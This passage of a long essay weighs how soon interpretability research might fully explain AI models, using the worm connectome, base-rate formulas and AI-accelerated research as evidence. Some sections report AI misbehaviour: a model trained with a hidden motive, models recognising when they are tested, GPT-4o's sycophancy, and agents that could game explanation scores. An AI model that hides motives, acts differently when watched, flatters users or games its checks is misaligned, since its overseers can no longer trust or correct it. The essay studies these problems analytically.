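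In 2026, Anthropic researchers took a different approach and translated a model's activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two extra copies of the model. One copy receives the activations from a single point in a text and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. If h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average list, the score is

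1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers repeated the couplet experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time.

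The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

However, the descriptions can be wrong. They sometimes mention phrases that do not appear in the text, which researchers can easily catch, but false statements about the model's reasoning are harder to detect. A high reconstruction score does not rule out false statements of this kind, as the tests of sparse autoencoders on artificial data showed.

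Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, and an AI agent tried to discover it. The agent succeeded in only 12 to 15% of attempts with the autoencoders' descriptions, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

Anthropic also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model had recognised a test. These signs appeared on 26% of problems in a popular coding test, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. There is no ground truth for what a model has recognised, but the large difference suggests that the descriptions reflect something real.

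Researchers can use these descriptions to find out what information a model has at a given point in a text, but not how the model computed it. The descriptions provide ideas to test rather than a full explanation, and they work on much larger models than the sparse circuits do. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* described another way to read a model, using a small set of internal patterns tied to the words it has "on its mind". These patterns are another candidate for a basic part, but the paper doesn't settle which candidate is right.

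### Whether full understanding is a sensible aim

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that researchers should not expect to explain AI models from the bottom up. They see the models as complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly interacting parts, which scientists usually study at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that fitting a terabyte-sized model into a summary short enough for a person to grasp, perhaps a kilobyte, would mean compressing it a billionfold. If so short a summary could capture what the model does, they argue, the model probably did not need to be so large.

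The modular addition network fits this argument, since a few lines of code could replace its 200,000 weights. But the argument, like Lillicrap and Kording's objection, is weaker when the goal is to explain one behaviour at a time.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger objection is that a short explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The Chinchilla study supports them, because the simplified account became unreliable when the researchers changed the letters. The bracket circuit is a counterexample, because explaining it led researchers to unusual cases in which the model fails. It shows that explanations can cover such cases, but it came from a small model trained to be readable, so the same may not hold for a frontier model.

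In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". That judgement is now out of date, since Anthropic has used an interpretability method to trace a model's fault to its training data. But they also recommended studying patterns across many units instead of individual neurons and circuits. A method that describes a whole list of activations at once comes close to that.

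They based their judgement on more than a decade of research. Barez and colleagues trace the effort back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that units in a neural network could learn to represent recognisable features. The worm's wiring diagram was published the same year, so researchers have had full access to some artificial networks for as long as biologists have had the map. But those early networks were tiny, and work on the circuits of large language models is only a few years old.

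In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts argues that if living things don't discourage biologists, AI researchers should be just as ambitious about closed, deterministic systems that people built. The 6502 microprocessor is also such a system, but the enthusiasts who explained it relied on knowing how engineers design chips. Interpretability researchers have no similar knowledge, because nobody designed the computations inside a language model.

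Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial tests for now, but he would still invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

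Nanda once hoped for full understanding but now considers it unrealistic. He told 80,000 Hours that models are too messy for researchers to understand enough of one to rule out deception. He still thinks partial understanding can be useful, and says he now sees a high chance of "a medium big deal", where he once saw a low chance of "an incredibly big deal".

One tool he favours is the probe, a simple statistical model that detects whether a particular piece of information is present in the activations. Nanda and his colleagues found that when people trick a model into helping with a harmful request, the activations still contain the information that the request is harmful, so a probe can flag it using little compute. A probe can be useful even though it explains very little about how the model works. Nanda cautions that few people have yet had the chance to try to defeat one.

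Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, defends the original goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

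Gao points to progress already made. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language skill using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be readable while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

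A commenter on Gao's article replied that no one can fully understand a model because models absorb more of the world's detail than a person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. This is difficult because other parts can compensate when researchers disable one, a problem Lieberum and colleagues also raised about their tests on Chinchilla. If Gao only wants explanations more reliable than today's, the commenter sees little difference between his aim and the more modest one.

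How far along the work is depends heavily on its aim. Nanda says probes already work well on frontier models. Gao thinks better measures of interpretability could lead to a readable model on the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

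## Whether one case can serve as a base rate

The worm argument's last premise is that the pace of past work indicates the pace of future work. Forecasters who use base rates assume the same thing, often with good results, but they normally take a base rate from many finished cases, and this argument relies on a single unfinished one.

### How forecasters use past cases

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish between singular information, about the case at hand, and distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot is singular information and the sales of other novels are distributional. People planning a project tend to rely on singular information. They think through the steps and ignore most possible setbacks because each one is unlikely. But if a project has 20 possible delays, each independent and 5%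 likely, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Kahneman and Tversky advise planners to ask how long similar projects usually take, an approach psychologists now call the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo attribute overly optimistic forecasts to the opposite habit, the inside view, and observe that people tend to treat their own problems as unique.

Kahneman learned this from experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated that it would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team carried on and finished eight years later.

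*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells this story and turns the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg used 172 finished road projects and found that 80% went over budget by no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of keeping a road within budget should therefore add 32% to the estimate. The equivalent figure is 57% for railways (46 projects) and 55% for bridges and tunnels (34 projects).

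The method has a fairly good record. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on it and described several comparisons in which it beat other methods, including one with 420 building projects in Turkey. In Iceland, where forecasts for transport projects were already quite accurate, a researcher found no clear reason to adopt it. But this evidence comes from projects like roads and housing, which people already know how to build.

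### What the worm lacks

Flyvbjerg wants a reference class to be broad enough for meaningful statistics, narrow enough for a fair comparison, and backed by credible data. The forecaster should also choose the cases before looking at how they turned out, and use the same definition of "finished" for all of them, such as a road opening to traffic.

The worm is a single case, so it can't show how much the time it takes to reverse-engineer a system varies. People also choose it because its outcome is striking. If biologists had simulated the worm in 1995, few people would now cite it in forecasts about AI. Someone who wanted an encouraging example could pick the 6502 microprocessor or the fruit fly's feeding circuit, where progress was much faster.

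There is no agreed measure of completion either. Whether biologists have finished depends on their goal, which could be to map the worm's wiring, explain a reflex or predict everything the animal does.

The work on the worm is unfinished, so forty years is only a lower bound on how long it will take. Suppose an unsolved problem always has a 50% chance of being solved within some fixed period, its half-life. The chance that it is still unsolved after 40 years is 6% if the half-life is 10 years, 50% if it is 40 years, and 93% if it is 400 years. Forty years without a solution is therefore good evidence against a very short half-life, but it hardly helps to distinguish a long one from an extremely long one.

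Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts have little relevant past data to draw on. One of their examples was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Predicting when researchers will understand frontier models looks more like predicting that cure than predicting the cost of a road.

### A formula that uses only the elapsed time

There is a standard way to make an estimate when the only thing known about a problem is how long it has gone unsolved. Suppose that researchers solve such problems at a constant rate k, so that the chance of a problem remaining unsolved for T years is e^(−kT). Nobody knows k. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, treats every value from zero up to some maximum K as equally likely and takes the average:

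S(T) = (1 − e^(−KT)) / KT

When KT is large, the exponential term almost vanishes and S(T) is close to 1/KT. The chance that a problem already unsolved for T years stays unsolved for another t is S(T + t)/S(T), or about T/(T + t). The chance that someone solves it in that time is the remainder:

t / (T + t)

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive the same formula differently. They start from Laplace’s rule, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed after n failures. The result changes if a forecaster counts months as attempts instead of years. Dividing time into ever smaller pieces removes this dependence and leads to t/(T + t).

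The table below applies the formula as of 2026 with three starting dates. The last is roughly when researchers began to systematically study circuits in artificial networks.

| Start of the count | T | Solved within 10 years | Solved within 20 years | Even chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm's wiring diagram, 1986 | 40 years | 20% | 33% | 40 more years |
| OpenWorm, 2011 | 15 years | 40% | 57% | 15 more years |
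| Interpretability, 2020 | 6 years | 62% | 77% | 6 more years |

The chance of success always reaches 50% after as many more years as have already passed, so each year of failure makes the remaining wait a year longer. This can happen even if the problem isn't getting harder, because many years of failure are evidence that the rate of success was low all along.

These estimates are also very uncertain. If we count from 1986, the formula gives a 25% chance of success within about 13 more years and a 25% chance that the work will take more than 120 more. The first row implies a 67% chance that the worm will take at least two more decades, which is only weak support for the claim that it will take decades.

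### Whether the formula is any good

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made the same formula famous in 1993 with a simpler argument. If nothing is special about the moment when someone observes a thing, that moment is equally likely to fall in the first or second half of the thing's life, so the thing has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. Gott tested his rule on 44 New York plays, predicting with 95% confidence that each would keep running for between 1/39 and 39 times as long as it already had. According to Ord, all 42 plays that had closed by 2016 fell within the range. But the range is very wide, and for the worm, counting from 1986, it runs from one to 1,560 more years.

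*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that Gott's argument works only for something whose age the observer doesn't know. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on what else the observer knows about how long such things last. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 pet dogs and, for each of the six that were over ten years old, offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered him two-to-one odds, but Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

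Caves concludes that the rule is the best guide only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Unlike dogs, research problems have no natural lifespan, so his objection is weaker here. But people know more about the worm than how long it has gone unexplained. For example, nobody had large-scale recordings of its responses to stimulated neurons until 2023. Ord similarly notes that Gott's version depends on "knowing exactly nothing" beyond the age.

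### Why the start date matters so much

The formula's only input is the elapsed time, so the estimate depends entirely on the start date. Historians of interpretability could defend dates other than 2020. Starting from Hinton's work in 1986, for example, would lower the ten-year estimate from 62% to 20%. Changing the start date for one field can therefore shift the estimate as much as switching from the worm to artificial networks.

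The formula also gives absurd results for new problems. One year after a field begins, it gives a 50% chance of success in the next year, however ambitious the goal. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs particularly badly when researchers have worked on something for a short time and have good reason to expect a long wait. Both conditions apply to the calculation for interpretability since 2020.

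In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson corrects this flaw. His subject was the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but the method applies to other research goals. He adds an estimate of how hard the problem looked before anyone started. If M is the number of years in which a forecaster would have expected an even chance of success at the outset, the simplest version of his method gives a chance of

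t / (M + T + t)

When M = 0, this becomes the original formula, so anyone who uses t/(T + t) is assuming that the problem looked as if it might be solved immediately.

To choose M, Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years. If M is 75, the chance of success within ten years is 8% counting from 1986, 10% from 2011 and 11% from 2020. The start date now makes little difference, because a few decades of failure are unsurprising for a problem that looked this hard from the beginning. But the result depends heavily on M, and the list leaves out goals that have not been reached. Davidson tries to allow for this with a more cautious estimate, equivalent to an M of about 300, which reduces all three figures to about 3%.

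### Counting effort instead of years

A year when two people work on a problem should count for less than a year when a thousand do. Ord notes that similar reasoning can apply to quantities other than time, so T can stand for the effort so far and t for the effort still to come.

Suppose that the total effort ever spent on a problem doubles every d years. The next d years then bring as much effort as all the past, so t equals T and the chance of success in that period is one half. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes the same point about people interested in when AGI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, the median one lives just one doubling before the end. Over any number of years y, the chance of success is

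1 − 2^(−y/d)

The formula no longer includes the start date. With a doubling time of three years, the chance of success within ten years is 90%, and with a doubling time of ten years it is 50%. If effort stayed at its current level, reaching a 50% chance would take about 1.44 doubling times instead of one, so the result doesn't depend entirely on continued growth.

Measuring time by hours worked instead of calendar years suits interpretability better than it suits the worm. Most of the effort on interpretability is recent, whereas work on simulating the worm never grew steadily and had barely begun by the late 1990s. A forecaster who counted working hours would therefore give very little weight to the first decade after the map and treat the worm's forty years as a considerably shorter period.

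Measuring effort also makes very early start dates less important. Davidson considers a skeptic who dates the attempt to build AGI from 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to automate their work. Almost 7,000 years of failure would make success in the near future look very unlikely. But if each year is weighted by the world's population, the period up to 1956 counts as only 168 modern years. In Davidson's central estimates, counting researchers' time instead of calendar years raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

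The effort version is still too optimistic for a hard problem, because it too leaves out any initial estimate of the difficulty. It also treats every hour of work as equally useful. If researchers solve the easy parts first, the next doubling of effort may achieve less than the last one did.

### Moving a duration from the worm to a network

Each calculation so far has forecast a problem from its own history. The argument from the worm uses the history of worm connectomics to forecast how long reverse-engineering neural networks will take, which requires a further assumption about how similar the two problems are.

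The formula can be adapted to show how much depends on this. Suppose that researchers solve networks at r times the rate at which they solve worms. After T years of failure on the worm, and ignoring what is known about networks, the chance of success on networks within t years is

rt / (T + rt)

If reverse-engineering neural networks goes at the same rate as reverse-engineering the worm, forty years of failure on the worm imply a 20% chance of success on networks within ten years. The chance rises to 71% if work on networks is ten times as fast, and falls to 2% if it is ten times as slow.

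The worm's history contains no information about r, so a forecaster has to estimate it by comparing the two tasks directly. This comparison matters more to the forecast than the number of years since 1986. Full access to a network's weights suggests a high value of r, while the size of frontier models and the range of things they do suggest a low one.

### Adding other cases

A larger reference class would make the base rate depend less on the worm. Two candidate cases come from the study of bacteria, where biologists also had a complete map before they understood what it described.

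In 1995, biologists sequenced the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with about 525 genes. Seventeen years later, a Stanford team led by Markus Covert published a computer model of the whole cell, covering every gene whose function was known. The model predicted with 79% accuracy which genes the bacterium needs to survive. The researchers had to take many of the model's parameters from other species.

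Working out what each gene does has taken longer. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with 473 genes, having removed almost every gene it could grow without. They did not know what 149 of them did, nearly a third, although biologists had been sequencing bacterial genomes for 21 years. They could read the whole genome and easily delete single genes, but this had not been enough to work out every gene's function.

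Sevilla and Erdil give a version of their formula for a record that includes successes. If there have been S of them in T years, the chance of at least one more within t years is

1 − (T / (T + t))^(S+1)

The worm adds 40 years, the whole-cell model 17 and gene function 21, for a total of 78. If the whole-cell model counts as a success, the chance of solving a similar problem within ten years is 21%, almost the same as the estimate from the worm alone. If it doesn't count, because it leaves out the genes of unknown function and gets about a fifth of its survival predictions wrong, the chance is 11%, so the estimate depends heavily on how success is defined. The calculation also assumes that all three problems have the same underlying rate, which is doubtful.

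Mathematics offers many more cases, and it is clear when each one is finished, because a conjecture is settled once someone proves or disproves it. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. The researchers used a statistical method that counts each open conjecture as unsolved up to its present age, which let them include open conjectures without guessing when they would be solved. The conjectures had a half-life of 117 years, which implies that an open conjecture has a 6% chance of being solved in any ten-year period.

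The list has biases, since conjectures that resist proof for long may become more famous, and people may forget old ones that nobody solved. It also reflects the pace of human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model made ten mathematical advances announced on a single day in August 2026, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. A half-life measured up to 2020 is therefore a poor guide to how quickly anyone will settle a conjecture now. Davidson used the conjectures as one of his reference classes for AGI but considered them the least informative, because proving a theorem is so unlike building a technology.

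The following table compares the ten-year estimates for interpretability that come from these choices.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance of success within 10 years |
|---|---|
| Interpretability's own history since 2020 | 62% |
| Worm, whole-cell model and gene function, counting the model as a success | 21% |
| Interpretability's own history since 1986 | 20% |
| Worm since 1986, assuming equal rates | 20% |
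| Worm, whole-cell model and gene function, counting no successes | 11% |
| Davidson's 11 ambitious goals, with interpretability starting in 2020 | 11% |
| Mathematical conjectures up to 2020 | 6% |
| Davidson's cautious estimate, with interpretability starting in 2020 | 3% |

The highest estimate is about twenty times the lowest, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. The lower estimates do suggest a wait of decades, but most of the evidence for that comes from other hard problems, and Davidson's list would support the same conclusion without the worm.

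### What a weak base rate is still good for

Kahneman and Tversky would probably still want forecasters to consider the worm case. They say that past cases provide "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions", though no guarantee of accuracy. No row of the table supports 95% confidence that researchers will fully explain frontier models within five years. The most generous calculation, which starts in 2020, gives 45%.

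The worm is also evidence of how well experts forecast this kind of work. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that when projects are too different to compare directly, a forecaster can compare how far each one exceeded its estimate. In 2011 Dalrymple expected to finish simulating the worm in two to three years. Fifteen years later nobody has, so the work has taken at least five times as long as he predicted. If Dario Amodei's estimate of five to ten years for an "MRI for AI" were wrong by the same factor, the work would take 25 to 50 years. The worm work has so far exceeded Kaufman's ten-year forecast by only half, and the same overrun would extend Amodei's estimate to 7.5 to 15 years.

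Two failed forecasts about one animal are too few to show reliably how much to correct other forecasts, and people remember Dalrymple's partly because it was so confident. The two failures are still a reason to widen the range of any forecast based only on a research plan. Forecasts that interpretability will certainly take decades need a wider range too, since Kaufman's estimate of hundreds of years for copying a human brain also rested on the worm and a few guesses.

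## How far automated research could shorten the time

Biologists did nearly all of the forty years of work on the worm without AI that could do research. The argument's last premise, that past pace is a guide to future pace, therefore depends on how much of the work AI can now do.

Suppose a project would take T years at the old pace. AI makes most of the work k times as fast, but a share s of the original time went on steps it can't speed up. The project now takes

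T × (s + (1 − s)/k)

years. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. For a project that would otherwise take forty years, it gives:

| Share of the time AI can't shorten | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest goes 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 years | 5 months |
| 10% | 7.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 22 years | 20 years |
| 90% | 36 years | 36 years |

If half of a forty-year project goes on slow steps that automation can't speed up, making everything else ten times faster saves 18 years, and a second tenfold speedup saves less than two more. The slow steps are different for a worm and for an AI model.

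### Animals, computers and ideas

For the worm, the slow steps are experiments on living animals. AI can analyse a recording quickly, but only after somebody has made it. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that takes a dataset and a research question, then analyses the data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. Scientists who tried it estimated that a full run produced findings that would have taken them about six months. Expert reviewers judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate, but only 58% of those that combined several pieces of evidence.

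In one run, Kosmos investigated why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. It reached the same main conclusion as the researchers who had collected the data, then tried to rule out a rival explanation. It couldn't do so conclusively because the researchers had measured how much of each chemical was present, but not how fast the brain was making it. Measuring that rate would require a new experiment on mice.

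Worm researchers would face the same limit. Haspel and colleagues' plan requires nearly two years of recording, which more set-ups would shorten but better analysis would not. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point about medicine in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and that the next question should be how to make the trials faster.

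Experiments on a network are computations, so an AI agent can run them itself. AI is also suited to much of the other work, such as labelling features. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. At ten minutes per feature, one person would need about 2,500 working years to label the 30 million. Anthropic uses an AI model to label them instead.

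Computing power and ideas are more likely to limit the work on a neural network. Some evidence on computing power comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a shortage of computing power has not yet held the research back much, but still could.

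Outsiders can't check these estimates properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimates also concern research that makes models more capable, rather than interpretability. If interpretability sped up by the same factor of two, forty years of work would take twenty.

A shortage of ideas is harder to measure. Interpretability researchers still disagree about what the basic parts of a network are, and more labour may not settle the question. Narayanan warns in a Substack note that researchers who all use similar AI models may come to have similar ideas. In that case, a thousand agents might produce few ideas that ten would not.

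### Old problems that AI solved in 2026

Problems that have gone unsolved for a long time can be solved suddenly. AFP reported in October 2026, in *‘Mixed feelings’*, that an engineer, Carter Church, had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

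A forecaster who knew only that a cipher had gone unread since 1809 would have given it less than a 1% chance of being solved in the next year. Such forecasts can be wrong about most of a list of problems at once because the problems aren't independent. Many of the ciphers had probably survived because few people had the skill and patience to work on them, and one new tool removed that shared obstacle.

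Video games are a closer parallel to neural networks. Hobbyists decompile old games, meaning they rebuild the source code from the finished program. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the administrator of decomp.dev, a website for such projects, who wrote that even a moderately sized game used to take several contributors years. The administrator closed the site in October 2026 because AI had made the work so much easier that the community no longer functioned. People still had a role, since AI speeds up the process "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". Some game versions that people rushed out with AI barely worked.

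### How far the parallel with decompilation goes

A compiler turns source code, which programmers can read, into machine instructions, usually discarding names and comments. In the strictest form of decompilation, hobbyists write new source code that compiles into a byte-for-byte copy of the original compiled file. An AI agent can write code, compile it, compare it with the original and try again thousands of times without needing a person to check the result. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) gives this automatic check as the reason the task suits AI agents.

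Researchers with a model's weights have the same full access to it as the hobbyists had to their games. The hobbyists still progressed slowly for years, until AI supplied the labour. If interpretability is also slow for lack of labour, it could speed up just as abruptly.

Decompilation is easy to automate because a program can compile the recovered code and check that it matches the original byte for byte. That kind of check doesn't help with a neural network, because an exact copy of a model doesn't explain how the model works. Even a game's code can match exactly while its functions still have names like "function_1042". Someone still has to work out that function_1042 makes the character jump, and the compiler can't check whether they got that right.

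Nobody wrote the computations inside a language model the way people write a game's source code, so there may be no short original program to recover.

The site decomp.dev displayed how much of each game people had rebuilt, which motivated them when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Its administrator also complained that once people could run AI just to raise the figure, it became a "hollow numbers game". In interpretability, a count of the features that AI has labelled could become equally hollow.

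### Tasks with and without an automatic check

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would reach 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, in early 2028. An interpretability project as long as the study of Chinchilla's multiple-choice answers would then fall within the horizon, if it were as easy to check as METR's tasks.

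ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the measurements and found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that would move the date by only about four months.

Performance on real work is a bigger uncertainty. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed that size, it would delay each milestone by about a year and a half, but Naam finds that it is growing.

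Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On test design, though, they have improved in a year from what METR calls "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

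Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One reason for such a gap is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly finds that the recent acceleration is mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

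Kapoor and colleagues also cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been too strict because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the agents failed at open-ended investigation, the part of research that interpretability seems to need most.

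### AI agents that explain networks

Agents can already do routine interpretability work. Barez and colleagues describe one that can test whether a model's activations reveal information about gender, choosing for itself which layers and text positions to examine.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 had to work out what each part does in six circuits that people had already explained in published papers. The agent started with a list of each circuit's parts and 20 example prompts. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, such as replacing a part's activations with those from a different prompt. It used about 14 experiments or other tool calls per part. A second AI model then judged which published explanation best matched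 each of the agent's descriptions.

The agent came close to the human researchers but did not consistently match them. The original studies had taken several people a long time, so even a slightly worse result could save a lot of work. But a simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one go, did about as well, so the agent gained little from being able to plan its own research.

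Both systems may also have had help, because Claude seemed to remember at least one of the published studies and could guess what some circuits did from the prompts alone. All the circuits came from models with seven billion weights or fewer, and people had found each circuit's parts beforehand.

It is also unclear how much agents benefit from looking inside a model. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading activations give agents no clear advantage over studying behaviour alone. Anthropic's search for a hidden motive is a partial exception, because written descriptions of the activations helped the agent.

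### Whether anyone can score an explanation

Haklay and colleagues graded agents' explanations against published ones, and found mistakes in the published ones. For example, researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word or word fragment. When Haklay's team checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous word or fragment in only 42% of cases. The grading would therefore have penalized an agent that described the head more accurately.

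When researchers plant a circuit in a network, they know the correct explanation of it. Khan and colleagues had two AI models grade their agents' descriptions of planted circuits and used the lower grade. They then compared these grades with those of human judges on 17 components, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.76 between the AI and human grades and 0.83 between the two human judges. AI can therefore grade explanations almost as consistently as people can when the right answer is known, but nobody knows the right answer for a frontier model.

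Haklay and colleagues propose a way to score an agent's descriptions of a model's parts without already knowing the correct ones. If the descriptions imply that two parts do the same job, researchers should be able to swap the parts without changing the model's behaviour much. This test is easy to automate, but it only checks whether the parts are alike, so an agent that described both wrongly in the same way could still pass.

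Checking whether an explanation predicts new cases is a more direct test, and the explanation of the bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model passed it. But Barez and colleagues note that an explanation based only on behaviour can also predict new cases. To test an explanation of the mechanism, researchers should therefore check whether it predicts what happens when they change a particular part of the model.

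People can score an explanation only on the inputs and changes they test. Agents trained to raise the score might learn to write explanations that pass the tests without being true. If researchers find a score that is hard to cheat, interpretability will become more like decompilation, and AI could speed it up enormously. Otherwise, agents will mainly save time on the engineering.

### Published target dates

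Amodei's April 2025 essay gives two dates, each for a different standard. Anthropic's goal is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also writes that he would "bet strongly in favor of" interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

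| Source | What should exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, on Anthropic's goal | interpretability that detects most model problems reliably | by 2027 |
| Amodei's own estimate | an "MRI for AI" | 2030 to 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that could replace the best human ones | probably 2027 |

Neither of Amodei's targets requires anyone to explain a whole model. A doctor can find a tumour on an MRI scan without knowing how the brain works. Anthropic could therefore reach both targets while the full understanding that the worm argument is about remained decades away.

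The goal for 2027 is also vague, because Amodei doesn't say how many problems count as "most" or how often a method can fail and still be reliable. Anthropic's agent usually missed a hidden motive, which would not meet any reasonable version of the goal. That was one difficult test on an older model, but the result suggests that Anthropic is still far from succeeding.

Amodei based the longer estimate on interpretability's "current trajectory" in 2025. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, research could go much faster than that for most of the period. Amodei thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027, but he gave this as a reason to hurry, not to expect the MRI sooner. Other researchers, such as Neel Nanda, have lowered the standard for success instead of changing the estimated date.

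### If models become harder to explain

AI that speeds up interpretability can also speed up the development of new models. Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Suppose a study takes six months and companies release a new model every six months. The study is then one model behind when it appears. If AI doubles the speed of both, the study takes three months but is still one model behind.

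Interpretability may even fall further behind. Companies can easily measure whether a model has become better at programming, but researchers have no equally good way to measure whether an explanation has improved. If AI makes the fastest progress on work it can check, it will probably help model developers more than interpretability researchers. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to model development.

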